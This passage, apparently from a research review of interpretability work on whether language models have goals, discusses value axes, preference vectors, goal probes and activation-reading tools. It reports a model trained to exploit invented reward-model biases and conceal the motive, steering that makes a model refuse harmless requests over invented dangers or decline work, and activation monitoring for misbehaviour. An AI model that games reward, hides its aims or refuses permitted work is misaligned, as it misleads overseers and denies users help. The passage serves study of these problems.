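| PopQA (factual recall) | 42.6 | 46.2 |
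| EntityQuestions (factual recall) | 27.2 | 24.2 |

Factual recall hardly changed, which suggests that the value neurons matter mainly for reasoning. But an edit that disrupts the model generally could produce the same pattern, because a long solution has more steps that can fail. If the edit ruined 3% of steps, 97% of one-step answers would be unaffected, but only 40% of 30-step solutions would be. Layer 2 is also where zeroing the value neurons did the least harm on MATH500, so zeroing them in other layers might harm recall more.

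It is also unclear why a model would need a forecast of how well it is doing to solve a problem. A forecast might help the model decide when to change its approach, but losing that help seems unlikely to cut accuracy to 1.2%. More likely, the units in layer 5 also carry information the model needs to write any solution.

Xu and colleagues call these experiments preliminary and name two possible confounds. Probes trained on different responses might select different neurons, and the selected neurons might overlap with units whose activations are unusually large. The researchers also compared the value neurons with several kinds of unusually influential units in layer 2. Zeroing the influential units never lowered accuracy on MATH500 below 65.8%, so the value neurons are at least not interchangeable with them.

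### Surprises along the way

In animals, dopamine neurons respond when a reward is better or worse than expected. Xu and colleagues looked for similar units in a language model by splitting its responses into paragraphs. At the end of each paragraph, they had the model finish the response several times and used the share of correct answers as the value. If 3 of 10 attempts succeed before a paragraph and 8 of 10 succeed after it, the paragraph has raised the value by 0.5. They trained another probe to predict changes larger than 0.3 and found that a small share of units, which they call dopamine neurons, was again enough to predict them.

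In the paper's examples, one such unit peaks when the model finds a key step and dips when it makes a mistake. But the correlation between predicted and actual changes averaged only 0.28 across all layers in one model. Using the probe to choose between four candidate paragraphs at each step still gave an average accuracy of 72.3% on MATH500 across three models, compared with 66.1% for choosing at random.

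Xu and colleagues trained the probes to predict correct answers, so both kinds of neuron are forecasts at best. The signal also seems to predate the reward training. The value neurons of the reward-trained model and those of the model it came from shared about 28% of their combined units, compared with 0.5% expected by chance.

The researchers define success as a correct answer, which may not be the model's standard. One could test this by telling the model to get every answer wrong. The value neurons' estimates should fall if the neurons track correctness, but stay high if they track success at whatever the model is currently doing. Even if the estimates stayed high, that would show only that they depend on a goal, not that these neurons store it.

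### Being on the right track

*The Value Axis* (Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey, 2026) looked for this more general kind of forecast in Qwen3-8B. It defines value as the likelihood that the model's current strategy will achieve its goals.

The researchers built their axis from 300 conversations in which a player tries to guess a hidden rule. The player rewrites one paragraph after another and gets +1 when the new version follows the rule and −1 when it doesn't. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the player's part in Qwen's style, which let them decide when the player would discover the rule.

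In one example, the rule is to include a dash. Once the player knows this, it turns "I just ate a sandwich" into "I just ate a sandwich – and I absolutely loved it". Before the dash the player has not yet met the rule, and after the dash it has. Jiang and colleagues ran such paragraphs through Qwen and calculated

value axis = average over conversations of (mean activations after the rule is met − mean activations before)

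The value reading for any other text is how closely its activations point in the same direction as this axis. On conversations with 25 new rules, the axis separated the words before the crucial point from those after it with an AUC above 0.95.

An axis that recorded only position in the paragraph could also do well on that test, because the words after the crucial point come later. But position can't explain the results from other kinds of text. After Qwen had answered questions from AIME, a difficult maths competition, the researchers asked whether its answer was correct, and the axis was higher on "yes" than on "no". When they asked whether the answer was incorrect, the axis was lower on "yes" than on "no". The axis also fell just before the model wrote something like "Wait" and changed its approach, and it was generally higher for working code than for the same code with its lines shuffled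 or with bugs added.

Steering had matching effects. When Jiang and colleagues added the axis to Qwen's activations, the model more often said a partial solution would lead to the right answer, backtracked less, and wrote shorter code with fewer comments. Subtracting the axis had the opposite effects.

So far this looks like confidence. To see how it relates to preference, the researchers trained 50 copies of Qwen, each to pick a particular word, such as "grapefruit", from a short list. They used direct preference optimisation, which makes one response in a pair more likely and the other less likely. Training raised the rate at which the copies chose their word from 27% to 88%. When the researchers placed each option in the model's own answer, the preferred word had the highest value in 36.2% of trials, up from 21%.

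Training that changed what the model chose had therefore also changed its value signal, but only in certain places. For ten of the copies, Jiang and colleagues also read the axis at the words in the user's message, where the options were only listed. The preferred word had the highest value there in 19.3% of trials before training and 20.2% after. They then took the original Qwen and steered an option in the user's message along the axis. This didn't make the model pick that option more often, and the rate was highest, at about 38%, with almost no steering.

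The value axis responds to the preferred word once the model has committed to it, because by then the model is doing what its training favoured. This is what we would expect of a forecast. Someone who wants soup already wants it while she is reading the menu, but her sense that dinner is going well depends on what she has ordered and how it turned out. Making her feel more optimistic while she reads the word "soup" need not make her order it.

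The failure to steer the choice may have occurred because, for example, the model ignores any edit to that part of the text. Jiang and colleagues have some evidence against this. They built another axis, the "boundary axis", by comparing whole paragraphs from just before and just after the player's first success. Steering an option along this axis raised the rate at which the model picked it from 37.7% to 44.1%. They suggest that the axis encodes how good something is in general, or how likely it is to please the user. However, the rise of 6.4 points is small, and the comparison isn't perfect because the two axes come from different layers.

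A forecast can still be evidence about a goal. If a mouse's forecast rises only when it nears cheese, there is some reason to think the mouse is after cheese. Jiang and colleagues propose using the value axis this way, to measure a model's goals without relying on its self-reports. For now it would be a weak detector, because the trained copies chose their word 88% of the time but the axis ranked that word first in only 36.2% of trials.

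The forecast can also spread to things unrelated to the goal. When the researchers told the trained copies to use their preferred word in variable names, the copies wrote code with fewer comments and type hints, much as they did when the researchers steered toward high value. Copies that had learned to avoid a word wrote longer code when they had to use it. The word "grapefruit" doesn't make a program more likely to work, so the signal seems to mix several reasons for confidence.

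Ordinary user requests also fit this account. Requests with a clear measure of success, such as extracting a figure from a text, score high on the axis, while politically sensitive questions, such as "is Taiwan China?", score low. The low score could equally reflect reluctance to discuss Taiwan or an expectation that no answer will satisfy everyone.

In *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis*, Han, Chalmers and Izmailov (2026) trained language models by reinforcement learning in a neutral maze, extracted vectors for rewarded and punished routes, and tested the vectors on unrelated tasks. The punishment vector favoured words for failure and impossibility, and steering with it made the models give negative reports about themselves. They interpret the vector as part of a general estimate of how well the system is achieving its goals, which they think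 the model already had before the maze training. Such an estimate depends on a goal but need not encode the goal itself, so a low value could mean that the model is failing at a maze, a proof or a poem.

### Fitting a scale to choices

In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026), Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues looked for preference itself. They call a representation evaluative if it encodes how favourable something is to the model in its current context, and descriptive if it encodes a property of the thing. A model could represent an ice cream as good, which is evaluative, or as cold, which is descriptive.

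They needed a measure of preference that didn't come from the network's activations, and took one from *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025). This method offers a model two options at a time and finds the utilities that best explain its choices. In a standard model of such choices, each option has an average utility μ and some random variation σ, and

P(A over B) = Φ((μ of A − μ of B) / √(σ² of A + σ² of B))

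Φ turns the fraction into a probability using the normal distribution. If both σs are 1 and A's average utility is 1.41 points higher, the fraction is 1 and the model picks A 84% of the time. The Elo scores that Brown and Young fitted to agents in mazes use the same idea.

Mazeika and colleagues found that the preferences of current language models are highly coherent, and that coherence increases with scale. They take this as a sign that value systems emerge in the models. Coherence alone can't show that, because a program that always picks the longer of two texts would have perfectly coherent preferences. Finding out why a model chooses as it does requires examining what the network computes about each option.

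Gilg and colleagues fitted utilities to 6,000 tasks, which included real requests to ChatGPT, competition maths and harmful requests. They then showed the model one task at a time and trained a linear probe to predict its utility from the activations at the end of the request:

predicted utility = w · activations + b

The weights, w, are their preference vector. Since the model saw only one task, the probe couldn't have detected which of two tasks the model was about to pick. This avoids a problem with the goal probes described earlier, which might have detected the agent's next step rather than its goal.

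For tasks the probe had not seen, the correlation between predicted and fitted utilities was 0.87 in Google's Gemma-3-27B and 0.94 in Qwen-3.5-122B. The correlations were still 0.83 and 0.87 when the tasks came from a topic left out of the training data. To compare this with a pure description, the researchers trained the same kind of probe on the output of a text encoder, a network that turns text into a list of numbers summarising its content. The probes on the language models predicted the utilities more accurately, especially on new topics.

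### Steering the choice

In Gemma, Gilg and colleagues added the preference vector to the words of one task and subtracted it from the words of the other. At the strongest setting, the model picked the task they had favoured about 99% of the time, and about 1% of the time when they reversed the signs. Random vectors of the same size had no effect. The preference vector worked about as well when one task was harmful and the other harmless.

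In a very similar test, steering an option in the user's message along Jiang and colleagues' value axis did not make Qwen3-8B pick that option. The preference vector therefore influences choices in a way that a forecast of the model's own success did not, although the two experiments used different models.

Steering with the preference vector can change Gemma's choices, but the model doesn't seem to need the vector to make them. When Gilg and colleagues removed that direction from the activations, even in the layer where steering worked best, the model made the same choice in 98% to 99% of pairs. Removing a random direction changed more choices. The researchers suggest that the computation is spread over many other directions. If so, deleting the preference vector would probably not remove a harmful preference.

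Steering also failed in Qwen-3.5-122B, although the probe predicted its utilities better than Gemma's. The gap between the strongest positive and negative steering was 6 percentage points, compared with 94 in Gemma. The trial used only ten pairs, and steering may be harder in Qwen because each token passes through only some of the model's parts. The evidence that the vector affects choices therefore comes only from Gemma.

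### Turning the model evil

Gilg and colleagues ran a rough equivalent of a devaluation test by changing Gemma's persona. By default, Gemma plays a helpful assistant. To give it an evil persona, they told it that it was Damien Kross, who enjoys suffering and finds constructive tasks disgusting.

They took 500 harmful tasks and wrote a harmless version of each on the same topic. They placed a response to each task in the model's mouth and read the probe at the end of the response. The table gives the average score of the harmful version minus that of the harmless one:

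| Persona | Preference vector in Gemma | Text encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful assistant | −4.52 | −3.23 |
| Evil | +1.15 | −1.01 |

A probe that only recognised harmful content would give the same difference in score between harmful and other tasks for both personas. The preference vector gave harmful tasks the higher score when the persona preferred them. It behaves more like ch in the toy mouse (the product of the cheese's position and the mouse's attitude to it) than like c (the position alone). Another persona, which claims to have feelings but isn't cruel, made the difference smaller without reversing it, so giving the model a persona isn't enough to cause the reversal.

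The text encoder received the same conversation, including the description of Damien Kross. Its score moved by 2.22 points but did not flip, while the preference vector moved by 5.67 points. Text content may therefore explain part of the preference vector's change. In a similar test with true and false statements, an instruction to lie flipped the encoder's score too. A text encoder can evidently pick up some of what a persona would favour, so outperforming it doesn't guarantee that a signal is a preference.

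The clean flip also occurred only in Gemma and only at the end of a response. At the end of the user's request, or in Qwen, the difference shrank toward zero but did not change sign.

Smaller changes of persona give more consistent support in both models. Telling the model "you adore cheese" or "you hate cheese" changed the probe's scores for tasks about cheese, and these changes correlated at about 0.95 with the changes in the model's choices. In another test, the researchers changed only the sentence describing an interest in a ten-sentence biography, then compared the scores of 50 tasks with and without that interest. The task matching that interest showed the largest difference in 36 of 40 comparisons in Gemma and 26 of 28 in Qwen.

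These tests still differ from giving rats a salt appetite, because the rats don't read a description of their new need. A model that reads "you adore cheese" is given information about what its character likes. It could use that information to predict the character's choices without being drawn to cheese itself, much as a reader can predict what Damien Kross will do next without being drawn to cruelty.

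### Obedience or preference?

The vector may instead track compliance with the persona's instructions. Damien Kross's instructions favour harm, so choosing a harmful task also means following them.

Gilg and colleagues reply that they could steer the evil persona into choosing helpful tasks. They argue that if the vector only made the model more obedient, adding it should push the evil persona toward the harmful task, whichever task they added it to. This rules out a vector that makes the model more obedient in general, but not one that labels a particular task as the one the instructions call for. Adding such a label to the helpful task would also make an obedient model choose it, for the same reason that overwriting the cheese's recorded position changes where a mouse goes even though it still wants cheese.

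Their other evidence is more helpful here. Some instructions gave the model conflicting preferences, such as loving maths but hating cheese, and the task was a maths problem about cheese. Although the instructions didn't specify which preference should take priority, changes in the probe's scores still correlated with the model's choices at about 0.88. The researchers also tested versions of a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, that got their characters from further training rather than a prompt. A probe trained on the ordinary model predicted the preferences of all 11 characters better than the ordinary model's own preferences did.

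But the ordinary model's probe had a correlation of −0.10 with the utilities of a Qwen-3.5-122B trained to be a sadist. Among the personas created by prompting Gemma, correlations were typically between 0.4 and 0.7. Perhaps heavy retraining creates a new representation of preference, or perhaps the probe depends partly on instructions after all. The Llama result makes the second explanation less likely, but it involves another model and milder characters.

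Open-ended conversations don't settle the question either. When the researchers asked the evil persona what makes a meaningful life, Gemma refused to play the role until they added the vector, and then it praised betrayal and downfall, which looks like obedience to the persona. But steering also made Gemma disobey when it had no persona instructions. Strong positive steering made it turn down work as beneath it, and negative steering made it refuse harmless requests because of invented dangers. Gilg and colleagues conclude that the evidence counts against simple compliance with the persona, but they concede that it doesn't rule out other explanations that involve following instructions or drawing attention to one of the tasks.

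### A preference or a mark of approval?

The vector may also encode general valence, meaning how good or bad something is. It separated true from false statements although it had been fitted only to choices between tasks. In Gemma, the average scores of true and false statements differed by 1.9 standard deviations. When Gemma played a compulsive liar, the gap was almost the same size in the other direction. The vector seems to track what suits the character, since the gap would not have reversed if it tracked truth itself. That could be a preference for saying true things or a more general approval.

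Approval and wanting often go together, but a critic can admire a film without wanting to see it again. To separate them, a researcher would need tasks that a persona approves of but doesn't want to do. One of Gilg and colleagues' personas, the slacker, comes close to this. It hates effort and would rather do ten easy tasks than one hard one, however worthwhile. A probe trained on the slacker's choices predicted them better than any other persona's probe predicted its own persona's choices, but it was the worst at predicting everyone else's. Perhaps it learned mainly how long or difficult a task is, which other personas care less about. If so, a probe fitted to choices can pick up whatever property drives them, and only a comparison across several personas reveals this.

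Steering changes what the model reports about a text as well as what it picks. In one experiment, a routine request concealed an ethical problem, such as a finance chief tipping off a friend about an unannounced acquisition. Adding the vector to the words that contained the problem suppressed the warning that Gemma would otherwise give. Subtracting it from the same part of a harmless version made the model raise false ethical concerns in 49% of cases, compared with 2% when the researchers steered a neutral passage instead.

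In the toy maze, an edit to motivation should change where the mouse runs but not which button it presses to report the cheese. The false warnings suggest that the preference vector changes both choices and reports. Gemma may have picked a harmful task under steering because it no longer detected the harm. One could test this by steering the model and asking it to sort tasks into harmful and harmless, without choosing between them. If it sorted them correctly under the same steering that made it choose the harmful ones, the vector would look much more like a motive.

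### Picking a task and pursuing a goal

Even a pure preference between tasks would be a limited kind of motive. In these experiments the model chooses once, does the task and stops. Someone who prefers tea when a waiter offers tea or coffee may not walk across town to get it. Pursuing a goal involves taking steps that have no appeal of their own, finding another way when one is blocked, and stopping when the goal is met.

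The choices are also between tasks for the model, not between states of the world. A model that prefers writing a story to solving an equation may not tend to bring about more stories. To find out, one would have to check whether the model still acted if the outcome were guaranteed, as Ward and colleagues did when they tested agents for intention. If a user said that another writer had already finished the story, a model that preferred writing would still have a reason to write it, but a model that wanted the story to exist would not.

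A goal must also last as long as its pursuit. A single paragraph of instructions can change the preference vector's readings, and Gilg and colleagues found no clear sign of a fixed set of preferences underlying all the personas. *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience*, a set of slides that discusses Gilg's work, attributes the effect more to persona modelling than to reinforcement learning. The preferences could still be real, since a persona that stays the same through a long task could pursue a goal throughout it. But a reading taken from the helpful assistant persona may not reveal what the same network will pursue under another persona.

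A researcher could test for pursuit by giving a model a job with many steps and two possible end products, such as a report and a working program. She would steer the model toward the program at the start, then remove the steering and block the easiest way to finish. If the model found another way to complete the program, the steering would have changed more than a single choice. An axis like Jiang and colleagues', built in the same model, could provide a separate check. Since that axis seems to track progress relative to a goal, it should now rise when the program passes a test and stay flat when the report gains a page. If it still rose with the report, the model would probably still be pursuing the report.

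## Can a language agent's goal be read apart from its picture of the world?

A user might paste in an email from Dana, a colleague who wants a project cancelled, and ask a language model to write a reply that will prevent the cancellation. To write a good reply, the model has to represent both Dana's aim and the user's, and it may also have an aim of its own. An investigator who finds a feature for "getting the project cancelled" has found the model's representation of Dana's goal, not a goal of the model's own.

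This problem did not arise with the maze mouse, because its maze contained cheese and walls but no one else's goals. Text is full of instructions, plans and characters' motives, which a language model registers as facts about the world, much as the mouse registers the cheese. The model's own instructions also arrive as text. When it reads "delete the old logs", it has perceived a request, which it may then carry out, refuse or misunderstand.

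Ordinary conversations make it hard to tell whose goal a probe reads, because developers train assistants to do what users ask. If the model's goal matches the user's in 95% of an investigator's examples, a probe that reads only the user's goal will be right about the model's goal 95% of the time. To catch the mistake, she needs examples where the two goals differ.

### A map decoded from text

The closest language-model equivalent of the maze mouse comes from Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model, steer an agent through grids written in symbols, with # for a wall, _ for an open square, A for the agent and G for the goal. The prompt contained the whole grid and an instruction to reach G in as few steps as possible, and the model chose one move at a time. The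 grids ranged from 7×7 to 15×15 squares and from completely open to maze-like.

To find out what the model registers, the researchers took its activations at the last few tokens before it began to reason. These tokens only format the conversation, so any information about the grid in their activations must have come from earlier in the text. The researchers attached the coordinates of one square to the activations and trained a probe to label that square as agent, goal, wall, open or outside the grid. Repeating this for every square produces what they call a cognitive map.

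A non-linear probe labelled about 70% of squares correctly, with a best result of 75.7% on 11×11 grids. It found 83% to 99% of the true goal squares, depending on grid size, and 72% to 100% of the true agent squares. But it also labelled neighbouring squares "goal" or "agent", which blurred the map, and it identified walls poorly. Its single best guess for the goal or the agent was on average less than two steps from the true square, even in the largest grids.

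A linear probe scored only 39.1% on the 11×11 grids, and Arghal and colleagues infer that the model stores the map non-linearly. The low score may have more to do with the probe than with how the model stores the map. For any one set of activations, a linear probe's score for each label changes at a constant rate across the grid, so the probe can assign each label only to a single unbroken block of squares. It could not reproduce scattered walls however the model stored them. Linear probes also failed at first on Othello-GPT because of the experimenters' set-up.

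### Mistaken about the grid, or not trying?

Arghal and colleagues then calculated the best moves on each decoded map and compared them with the model's moves. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the true grid were right on the decoded map, ranging from 37.4% in the most maze-like grids to 88.4% in grids with few walls.

Comparing an agent's moves with both the grid and the agent's own map of it helps to separate a false belief from a missing goal. If the moves fit neither, the agent may lack the goal or the skill to reach it. From this evidence, Arghal and colleagues attribute a substantial share of the model's failures to a poor picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

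An appendix to the study weakens that conclusion. In 7×7 grids, 86.6% of the moves that were wrong on the decoded map were right on the true grid. In 15×15 grids, 61.1% were. Combined with the model's accuracy, these figures imply that in the smallest grids about 9% of all moves were right only on the true grid and about 1% only on the decoded map. In the largest grids, the shares were about 13% each. If the model acted on the decoded map, that map should predict its moves better than the true grid does whenever the two disagree. It does worse in small grids and no better in large ones, so many of the map's errors probably come from the probe rather than the model.

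Some wrong moves would also fit an incorrect map by luck. In an open grid with the goal up and to the right, two of the four moves are correct. If a map put the goal in a random diagonal direction, about half of the model's wrong moves would be correct on that map. The decoded maps are much more accurate than that, so luck should explain fewer of the matches. Comparing the moves with maps decoded from other grids would show how many fewer.

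When the researchers also tried keeping 3, 5 or 10 candidate positions for the agent and the goal instead of one, the decoded maps accounted for more of the moves than the true grid did. They interpret this as a sign that the model plans under uncertainty about where things are. That may be right, but adding candidate positions also makes any move more likely to be right for at least one of them.

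After the model reasoned about its move, the map probe's accuracy fell from 75% to 60%, while another probe's accuracy at predicting the next move rose from 41.5% to 66.5%. The activations just before the answer therefore contain less information about the scene and more about the action. Neither the scene nor the action is a goal, and an investigator who looked for a goal only at the end of the reasoning might find little besides the model's next move.

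### Would the probe find a square the agent avoids?

In every prompt, the square containing the letter G was also the one the instructions called the goal and the one the model was supposed to go to. A probe that learned to label squares "goal" could have relied on the letter, the instruction or the model's destination.

The probe would probably have given much the same reading if the prompt had told the model to stay as far from G as possible, since the model, like the cheese-avoiding mouse, would still have needed G's position. A reading that instead marked the far corner the model was heading for would have shown that the probe was decoding the model's destination.

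A cleaner design would put two letters, G and H, on every grid and vary which one the prompt says to reach. A probe that marks G every time is detecting the letter, whatever the goal. If the probe's output changes with the prompt, it tracks at least the instruction, though the model might represent an instruction without following it. The investigator needs runs in which the model does not follow the instruction to tell whether the probe tracks the instruction or the model's goal.

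Arghal and colleagues found that a useless key could draw the model away from the goal it was given. In grids where a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When they removed the door, leaving the key with no use, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves went toward the key. In other grids, with two equally short routes and a useless key on one of them, the model collected the key in 67.3% of runs. It reached the goal in 71.4% of those runs, compared with 75.5% in matching grids without a key.

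They suggest that the model associates keys with progress in games and does not always suppress this association when the prompt gives it another goal. The model might therefore want the key in some weak sense. Or it might believe it needs the key, since the prompt explains what keys and doors are for. In that case, its goal is still G, but it is mistaken about the grid.

The cognitive map could help. It has no label for keys, so the probe has to give the key's square some other label. If the probe labeled that square a goal in runs where the model made a detour and an open square in runs where it didn't, the probe would be tracking more than the letter G. If the label were the same in both, that would suggest the probe reads only the scene.

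### Replacing one layer or all of them

For activation patching, the researchers made pairs of 7×7 grids that differed only in the position of the agent or the goal and had no correct move in common. They then replaced the model's activations on one grid with those from the other. Patching a single layer never changed the model's move in 456 attempts, whether at the grid tokens or at the tokens where the probe had worked. Patching every layer at once changed it, but only at the grid tokens or at the token just before the answer. As a check, they patched between grids with the same correct move, and the model's move stayed the same in all 144 cases.

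Arghal and colleagues conclude that the information is spread across layers. The failed edits fit that conclusion, but the successful ones add little support, because they would probably have worked wherever the model kept its goal. Replacing the grid tokens in every layer gives the rest of the network nearly the same input as retyping the grid with G somewhere else. Replacing every layer at the last token before the answer comes close to replacing the answer. A goal would have to lie somewhere between what the model has read, which the first edit changes, and what it does, which the second changes.

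The failures show that the probe's map cannot be used to control the model's behaviour. Replacing one layer's activations at the tokens where the probe could find the goal did not change where the model went.

### Knowing what scores well and trying to score well

In the grid, the model's goal was in the prompt. Marks and colleagues (2025) instead used training to give a language model a hidden goal and the knowledge needed to pursue it, then asked four teams to identify the goal. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes the stages of this training, repeated on Llama 3.3 70B.

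The objective involves reward models, the programs that score a language model's responses during training. The first stage of training used invented documents about 52 biases that reward models supposedly have. *Diff Mining* (2026) lists some of them, including a bias toward recipes that contain chocolate, even when it is completely inappropriate. These claims are false, so the model is very unlikely to have learned them elsewhere. After this stage, it had a new belief about what scores well.

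Sheshadri and colleagues then trained it to act on that belief. They had the model write several responses to each request, counted how many of the biases each one exploited, and used preference optimisation to make responses with higher counts more likely. Finally, they trained it to hide what it was doing. Before this last stage, the model would explain its odd habits by citing the biases, but afterwards it almost never did, even when the questioner already knew what it was hiding.

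The second stage left out five biases, so the model had read about them but had never been rewarded for exploiting them. After training, it exploited these more often too. A model that had come to want high scores would have had reason to do this, since it already believed that these five biases raise them, whereas a model that had only learned separate habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, would not. Nobody can observe the belief and the want separately here, but together they predict the new behaviour. A less interesting explanation is that the second stage strengthened everything the documents had taught.

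Sheshadri and colleagues also looked inside the model with a sparse autoencoder that other researchers had trained on the original Llama. One feature was active wherever the model exploited a bias, for example when it recommended a film for no reason, wrote a whole number with a decimal place or urged the user to vote. It was also active when the model read the invented documents, especially at the descriptions of the biases. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that the model had linked what it read to what it was doing.

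The feature may reflect what the model knows rather than what it pursues, like the honesty feature, which would appear even in a model that only knows what "honesty" means. In the original Llama, the feature responded mainly to technical and scientific text, including text about machine learning, so it may not be specific to reward models.

To tell the two apart, an investigator could train four versions of the model and compare their features while they write a recipe:

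| Training | Knows the biases | What it does about them |
|---|---|---|
| Documents only | Yes | Little |
| Documents, then reward for exploiting the biases | Yes | Exploits them |
| Documents, then reward for avoiding them | Yes | Avoids them |
| Reward for the same responses, without documents | No | Exploits them from habit |

A feature that represents knowledge should be present in the first three versions and missing from the fourth. A feature that represents pursuit should differ between the second and third versions, which have the same knowledge but use it in opposite ways. Comparing against the fourth version helps avoid mistaking a habit of mentioning chocolate for an attempt to please a reward model.

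The investigator could also run a devaluation test fairly easily by telling the model that the latest reward models penalize chocolate. If the model is pursuing high scores, it should leave chocolate out of its recipes, and a feature representing chocolate as a means to a high score should weaken. If it keeps adding chocolate, the behavior is probably a habit.

*Diff Mining* compares the words a model favours before and after further training. It recovers many of the hidden topics from a model of this kind, picking out words such as "chocolate", "Kotlin" (a programming language that appears in one of the biases) and "AI". Such a list would be useful to an auditor, but it would not show whether the model was trying to exploit anything, because a model could also come to favour these words after being trained on documents about chocolate and reward models.

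### Translating activations into sentences

A sentence can express distinctions that a list of words cannot, such as the difference between wanting to add chocolate and knowing that chocolate scores well. Several recent tools translate activations into sentences. In Anthropic's natural language autoencoder, one copy of the language model writes a description of an activation, and another copy tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Training rewards both copies when the rebuilt activation resembles the original.

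Anthropic tested the method on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with the hidden objective about reward models. An automated auditor had to discover the single motive behind the model's odd behaviour without seeing the training data that caused it. The auditor succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts with the autoencoder, and in less than 3% with other tools. Earlier tools had helped auditors trace the behaviour to the training data, which an auditor of a real model might not have or might not recognise.

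Even so, the auditor failed at least 85% of the time. Its successes also raise the same doubt as the feature in Llama. The model had learned about reward models' biases before it learned to exploit them, so a description that mentioned the biases might reflect only what the model knew. The auditor could then guess the motive from that description and the model's strange recipes. Running the same audit on a model that had only read the documents would show how often the descriptions lead the auditor to attribute a motive to a model that doesn't have one.

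The training method is another reason for caution, because it may only weakly penalize a description that mistakes wanting for avoiding. For example, an activation might have two parts, a topic of size 10 and an attitude to that topic, which is +1 for wanting and −1 for avoiding. A description that gets the topic right but the attitude wrong would lead to (10, −1) instead of (10, 1). The squared error is 4, compared with a total squared size of 101, so the description still accounts for about 96% of the activation. Attitudes may make up a larger share of real activations, in which case the penalty would be larger.

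Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, acknowledge that the training does not explicitly reward faithful descriptions of activations. They find that the descriptions become more informative anyway and reveal user traits the model has inferred, such as gender or occupation. An investigator who reads "wants to get out of the contract" in a description would therefore have to work out whether this is the model's own goal or one it has inferred the user has.

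The descriptions are sometimes false. In one case, the autoencoder produced a phrase about a white jacket that appeared nowhere in the conversation. Anthropic notes that a reader can check such inventions against the text, but claims about the model's reasoning are harder to verify. Its researchers read the descriptions for recurring themes and look for independent evidence before relying on them. Themes are a reasonable guide to what a model is representing, but they don't separate goals from beliefs, since "wants to avoid detection" and "expects to be detected" share a theme.

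### Asking questions about activations

An activation oracle is a copy of a language model trained further to answer questions about activations that researchers feed into it, so investigators can ask their own questions. The oracles in *Activation Oracles* (2025) learned from about a million examples. Each was trained on activations from an ordinary model, and researchers could then use it on altered versions of that model without further training.

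*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) lists made-up answers and vagueness among the faults of activation oracles. It also describes a more basic problem, text inversion, in which an oracle may be able to reconstruct the surrounding text from an activation and then answer from that text. If the activation comes from a conversation about tomato soup, the oracle can work out that the user asked for a recipe and reply that the model's goal is to write one, which is the same answer anyone would give after reading the request.

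A hidden objective is a good test for this because two models can read the same request for soup and have different aims. A reader with only the text would have to give the same answer for both. An oracle that correctly told them apart would be using information in the activations that is not in the text, but that information could still be the model's knowledge of the biases rather than its aim. Ruling this out would require testing the version trained to avoid the biases.

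Researchers have already used oracles to ask about a model's attitudes. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), they ask an oracle whether a model believes it is in an evaluation or in real use, and compare the oracle's scores for the two answers. Because an oracle may favour whichever option comes last, they ask again with the options reversed and average the results. Researchers could also ask about goals in both orders, for example "Is the model trying to include chocolate or to leave it out?" This is better than asking what the model is thinking about, because knowing that the topic is chocolate doesn't help the oracle choose between the two answers.

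Other tools produce concepts instead of sentences. The J-lens reads out the concepts that a model represents at its intermediate layers, and Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that more reliably finds the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning. For example, if the model has to work out which country a city is in before it can name the currency, such a tool might produce the country's name. This helps in following a calculation, but, as Chalmers pointed out, a list of active concepts doesn't show what attitude the model takes toward them.

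These tools are becoming more important because models now do more of their thinking without writing it down. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) gives this as a reason for Anthropic's interpretability team to turn toward monitoring activations directly. He writes that investigations of misbehaviour often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. The company already bases some of its monitors on tools that translate activations into text, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. A rough theme may be enough for a monitor that passes suspicious cases to a human, but it is not enough to decide whether a model meant to do harm.

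### Did the model mean to write "bread"?

So far the investigator has tried to read the goal from outside, but a model might also keep a record of its own intentions that it can consult later. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested whether models can report on their internal states. He injected vectors for concepts into their activations and asked the models about those states. Because he knew which concepts he had injected, he could check the models' reports against them.

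*Emergent introspective awareness in large language models*, an online summary of the work, describes an experiment on intention. The researchers wrote an out-of-place word, "bread", into one of the model's responses. In the next turn, the model normally disowned the word as an accident. When the researchers also injected a vector for "bread" into the activations from before the response containing the word, the model accepted it as intentional. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 showed this effect most strongly.

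A model can look back even though it produces each reply separately, because a transformer's calculations for a new word draw on the activations for all the earlier ones. The text was the same in both cases, so a model that judged only from the text would have denied meaning to write "bread" both times. Only the earlier activations differed, so the model's judgement of what it had meant to write must have depended on them.

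Even so, the model may not have consulted an intention. The injected vector represents the concept of bread, not a plan to write the word. If Dana finds the word "bread" in her notes and remembers being hungry, she may conclude that she meant to write it, whether or not she did. The model may likewise treat any earlier activity of a concept as a sign that it chose the word. To test this, one could bring up bread in the user's message, perhaps in a remark about a bakery, and then insert "bread" into the model's reply. If the model still disowned the word, it would have to be distinguishing a concept it had read about from one it was about to express.

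Lindsey reports that models have some ability to recall earlier internal representations and to tell them apart from text they have read. This is close to the distinction an investigator needs between a goal the model has perceived and one it holds. However, it only distinguishes where a concept came from. A model writing a crime story could generate the thought of a burglary without having read about one and without having burglary as a goal.

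*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated Lindsey's injection test on large open-source models. The models could detect that something unusual had happened even when they could not reliably identify the injected concept, and they often guessed common, concrete words such as "apple". If the same is true of the models in the bread experiment, the injection might have made them less sure about the whole exchange and so more likely to accept whatever it contained. The obvious control is to inject "bicycle" and see whether the model still accepts "bread". If it accepts the word only when the injected concept matches, it must have got some information about the content from its earlier activations.

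### Its own goal or somebody else's

An investigator could test for ownership directly by giving the same aim to different parties. Take a file that someone may want to keep or delete. She codes the model's aim m, the user's aim u and a character's aim k as +1 for keeping the file and −1 for deleting it, writes prompts for all eight combinations, and fits

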